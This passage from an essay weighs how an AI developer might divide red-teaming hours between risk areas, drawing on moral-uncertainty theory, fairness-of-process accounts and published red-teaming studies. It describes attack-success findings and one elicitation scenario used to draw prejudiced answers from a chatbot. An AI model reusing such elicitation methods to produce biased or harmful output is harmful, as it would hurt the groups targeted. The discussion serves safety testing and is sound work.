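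The developer could instead set a ceiling on personal risk. In the example, meeting a ceiling of 300 per million takes about 102 hours, or 204 if testing in the small language works half as fast. A ceiling protects people better than a fixed number of hours, but it could use up the budget where testing barely works, so the developer would still need to limit the hours.

Displacement is the reason to settle the cyber hours separately, but the list of routes and the guess about how many attackers will switch are arbitrary. If a third language were equally useful to attackers, the full procedure would give area D 266 hours instead of 303, and 257 units of harm would remain there instead of 188.

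Severity weights rest on the view, shared by many members of the public, that harm to badly-off people matters more. The figure of 1.7 comes from English health policy and was influenced considerably by politics. Without any weight, the full procedure gives teenagers 178 hours and leaves 359 units of harm in total. With a weight of 2.6, they get 321 hours and the total is 384. The weight therefore greatly increases the teenagers' hours but raises total harm by only 25 units. It doesn't change the hours for area C, because the floor already provides more than any of these weights would.

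The developer keeps a reserve because the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten. Half of it could pay for 300 random conversations in the small language, and the other half for testing risks missing from the list, such as fraud against that language's speakers. The reserve's size is a guess, which the developer can test by working out how likely a large error would have to be to justify the cost of checking for it.

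The floor already provides part of the protection that the reserve is meant to provide. If the true harm in area C is 500 units instead of 50, and attackers don't move between areas, a split with no hours there leaves 272 more units of harm than the best possible split. With the floor, the excess is 108. A developer that sets generous floors can therefore keep a smaller reserve for the areas they cover.

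Under the full procedure, testers would spend about 276 hours in the small language, counting the floor, half the cyber hours and half the reserve. Minimising expected harm gave the language no hours. Most of the 276 hours guard against attackers and mistaken estimates, so the case for testing in the language doesn't depend mainly on fairness.

### When the developer is unsure which rule is right

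The order of the layers builds in a compromise between the rules, and someone could ask why that compromise is the right one. Philosophers study the general problem as moral uncertainty. A person may be fairly confident in one moral theory and still give another some chance of being right. The chance she gives each theory is her credence in it.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe a donor torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. Their intuition is that she should split her money in proportion to her credences. Suppose the invented developer has 90 per cent credence in minimising expected harm and 10 per cent in maximin. It would then allocate 100 hours by maximin, all to area C, where the risk is greatest. This matches the floor in the first table. Someone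 who accepts proportional splitting can therefore read a 100-hour floor as a 10 per cent credence in maximin, and argue about whether that credence is too high or too low.

A proportional split can fail because half measures sometimes achieve nothing or do harm. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a flood with giraffes trapped in one mineshaft and canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves the animals in it, and leaving both open saves some of each. A proportional split of the bricks would partly block both shafts, and all the animals would die. Red-teaming has milder versions of this problem. If a filter for the small language takes 40 hours to build, a developer with 3 per cent credence in maximin would set aside only 30 hours, which is too few to build it.

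The most popular method among philosophers, called maximising expected choiceworthiness, scores each option by every theory and averages the scores, weighted by credence. It needs a common scale, and it isn't clear that different theories share one. In the example, the developer would have to decide how many units of total harm a cut of one per million in the greatest risk is worth, and neither rule determines the answer. With the same credences of 90 and 10 per cent, area C gets no hours if the answer is 0.1 units, 85 hours if it is 1 unit and 255 if it is 5.

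Bargaining avoids the common scale. The developer imagines a representative for each rule and asks what they would agree on. (An older proposal, the moral parliament, has the representatives vote.) In the version that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, examine, the agreement is the option that maximises

(gain by rule 1)^p₁ × (gain by rule 2)^p₂

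where p₁ and p₂ are the credences. Each gain is the improvement, by that rule's own measure, over what would happen if the talks failed. Doubling one rule's units doesn't change the answer, so a rule can't win simply by claiming that its stakes are enormous.

But nobody is really negotiating, so nothing determines what would happen if the talks failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several possible outcomes and find no obvious choice. If the developer gives the two rules equal credence and failed talks would mean no testing, the bargain leaves 336 units of harm and a greatest risk of 86 per million. If failed talks would mean the equal split instead, it leaves 294 units and a greatest risk of 132 per million. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. Kaczmarek and colleagues defend bargaining and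 take the proportional split as the outcome of failed talks.

A developer that doesn't want to assign credences could minimise its greatest regret. For each split, it works out how far the result falls short of the best that each rule could achieve, then picks the split whose larger shortfall is smallest. The chosen split depends on how the developer measures a shortfall. Measuring it as a share of the distance between the expected-harm and maximin results leaves 320 units and a greatest risk of 97 per million, while measuring it as a multiple of the best result leaves 458 units and a greatest risk of 52 per million. The method also gives the same weight to a rule that the developer thinks almost certainly wrong as to one it firmly believes.

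Minimizing regret works better when the uncertainty is about facts, because both shortfalls are then measured in units of harm. If area C might start at either 50 or 500 units of harm, giving it about 185 hours keeps total harm within about 35 units of what the best possible split would achieve in either case. That is more hours than the floor provides, and the justification doesn't depend on fairness. But it would be too many if the higher figure had only a one in a hundred chance of being correct.

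When hours can be divided freely, the proportional split seems the easiest of these methods to explain and to challenge. All of the calculations give the small language some hours, except expected choiceworthiness with a very low value on the greatest risk. A developer that is seriously unsure between the two rules would therefore need a special reason to give area C no hours.

### Giving reasons that others can challenge

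Health services face the same disagreement about principles, and many have turned to the fairness of the process. The best-known account comes from the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, set four conditions:

- Publicity: the decision-maker publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that the people affected can agree are relevant.
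- Revision: people can challenge a decision, and new evidence or arguments can change it.
- Enforcement: someone makes sure that the decision-maker meets the other three conditions.

A developer could meet the revision condition by promising to rerun its check of 300 conversations whenever a user group submits credible evidence of failures in its language. It could meet the enforcement condition by giving outside reviewers access to the record of hours. The relevance condition is harder to meet, because the risk of lawsuits explains much of current testing, and a speaker of the small language has no reason to accept that risk as grounds for leaving her out.

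Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, objects that almost any consideration can pass as relevant. Daniels has cited England's NICE as a success for the approach, but Badano points out that NICE has kept adding considerations to cost-effectiveness, including severity, innovation and priority for children. With no explicit rule for weighing them, people settle conflicts by intuition, and habit or vested interests can decide the outcome without anyone noticing. The invented developer could defend every row of the first table with a relevant reason. It can partly answer Badano's objection by publishing its floor and weights before it calculates the hours, so that outsiders can check whether it followed them.

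Friedman (2008), in *Beyond Accountability for Reasonableness*, wants more public involvement at every stage and would consider reasons of all kinds on their merits. Charlton and DiStefano (2024), in *The ethical canary*, doubt that a fair process is enough. A fair coin toss makes either result fair because neither side of the coin is morally better, whereas some ways of allocating health care are better than others. They also propose testing whether an institution's policies and its decisions in particular cases fit together. Under that test, a developer that announces a weight of 1.7 for teenagers but gives them fewer hours than the weight implies would need to explain the difference. Passing the test wouldn't prove the split right, since a developer can apply a bad rule consistently.

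These objections show that process can't replace arguments about harm and fairness. Publishing the reasons for the split still helps, because people outside the company can then find errors in them.

### What to publish

If a developer keeps its entire test plan secret for security reasons, its users cannot judge whether it divided the budget reasonably. *Ethics of access to newly approved expensive medical treatments* describes a similar problem in the Netherlands, where the government keeps the results of its price negotiations with drug companies confidential, so outsiders cannot judge whether its decisions to cover a drug are reasonable.

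The developer can publish the split between areas, the floors, the weights and the results under other assumptions, because they give an attacker almost no help in getting past a safeguard. It can show outside reviewers what it has to withhold from the public, such as working prompts and unrepaired failures, and publish the failures once the repairs have held up. Floors make openness easier, because a published plan that gave a language no testing hours would show scammers which language to use.

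Test instructions are a borderline case for disclosure. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 automated attacks on five models, changing only the instructions given to the attacking program. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm. A developer that gave examples to its cyber testers and definitions to its testers in the small language might therefore find a difference between their results that came from the instructions. Feffer and colleagues want developers to disclose at least such properties as the length of the instructions, whether they contained examples and the time allowed. Readers could then interpret a failure rate without being given a ready-made attack.

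### What affected groups can add

*What justifies public engagement in health financing decisions?* (McCoy, Dellgren and Emanuel, 2025) distinguishes two reasons for involving the public. One is to learn what people value, which calls for a representative sample. The other is to learn facts from experience, which calls for the people most likely to use the service. A developer could ask a representative panel how large the floor should be and how to set the weights, and ask speakers of the small language what a dangerous answer looks like.

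A developer shouldn't expect the panel to favour the worst-off. McCoy and colleagues describe a public consultation in Israel that deliberately included extra members of minorities and new immigrants. Four of its six groups would have let patients pay to choose their doctor in public hospitals, and five would have kept charges for medical services, because both brought in money for the health system. A developer that wants a floor for reasons of fairness should argue for it openly rather than rely on a panel to supply it.

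The evidence on how well affected people find harmful outputs is encouraging but limited. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that many Koreans look down on. Each had 45 minutes to draw prejudiced answers about such graduates from a chatbot. They succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts, or about three and a half successes per hour of testing and a little over one per hour counting training, rest and interviews. Many based their prompts on experience. One participant, a private tutor, asked for a scene in which a parent interviews a tutor from a regional university and then mocks the tutor to a friend. The study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it doesn't show that insiders find more. The paper cites earlier work in which members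 of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did, which suggests that outsiders may rate severity too low.

The work also hurt some participants. Distress rose sharply during the session, and participants came away with a lower opinion of how others see their group, although their self-esteem didn't measurably change. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support, even though the researchers had screened out applicants with signs of trauma. Participants also reported a greater sense of agency. For area B, a developer should not ask teenagers in crisis to do this work. Clinicians, parents and adults who have recovered from a crisis could supply much of the same knowledge at less risk.

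Larger exercises show that it matters a great deal what participants are allowed to decide. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a US pilot that was open to any adult resident and enrolled 457 people. The organisers chose the scenarios in advance, including getting a meal planner to give harmful advice and a film guide to reveal spoilers. They drew the testers for a follow-up event from the 30 highest scorers, which is a sensible way to find skilled attackers but a poor way to find the people most at risk. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note a wider complaint that developers consult affected communities without giving them any power over decisions.

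Singapore's 2024 exercise gave participants more say by having them help name the three main concerns about bias in each of the nine countries before testing began, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*. Campaign Asia reports that 86.1 per cent of the biased answers they found took only one prompt, so ordinary users could plausibly meet them too. IMDA (2025) acknowledges that checking the answers was slow because every reviewer had to be proficient in both English and a regional language. A developer that sets aside a minimum share of the budget for a small language should expect to spend much of it on such reviewers, and should invite speakers to help write the list of risks before testing begins.
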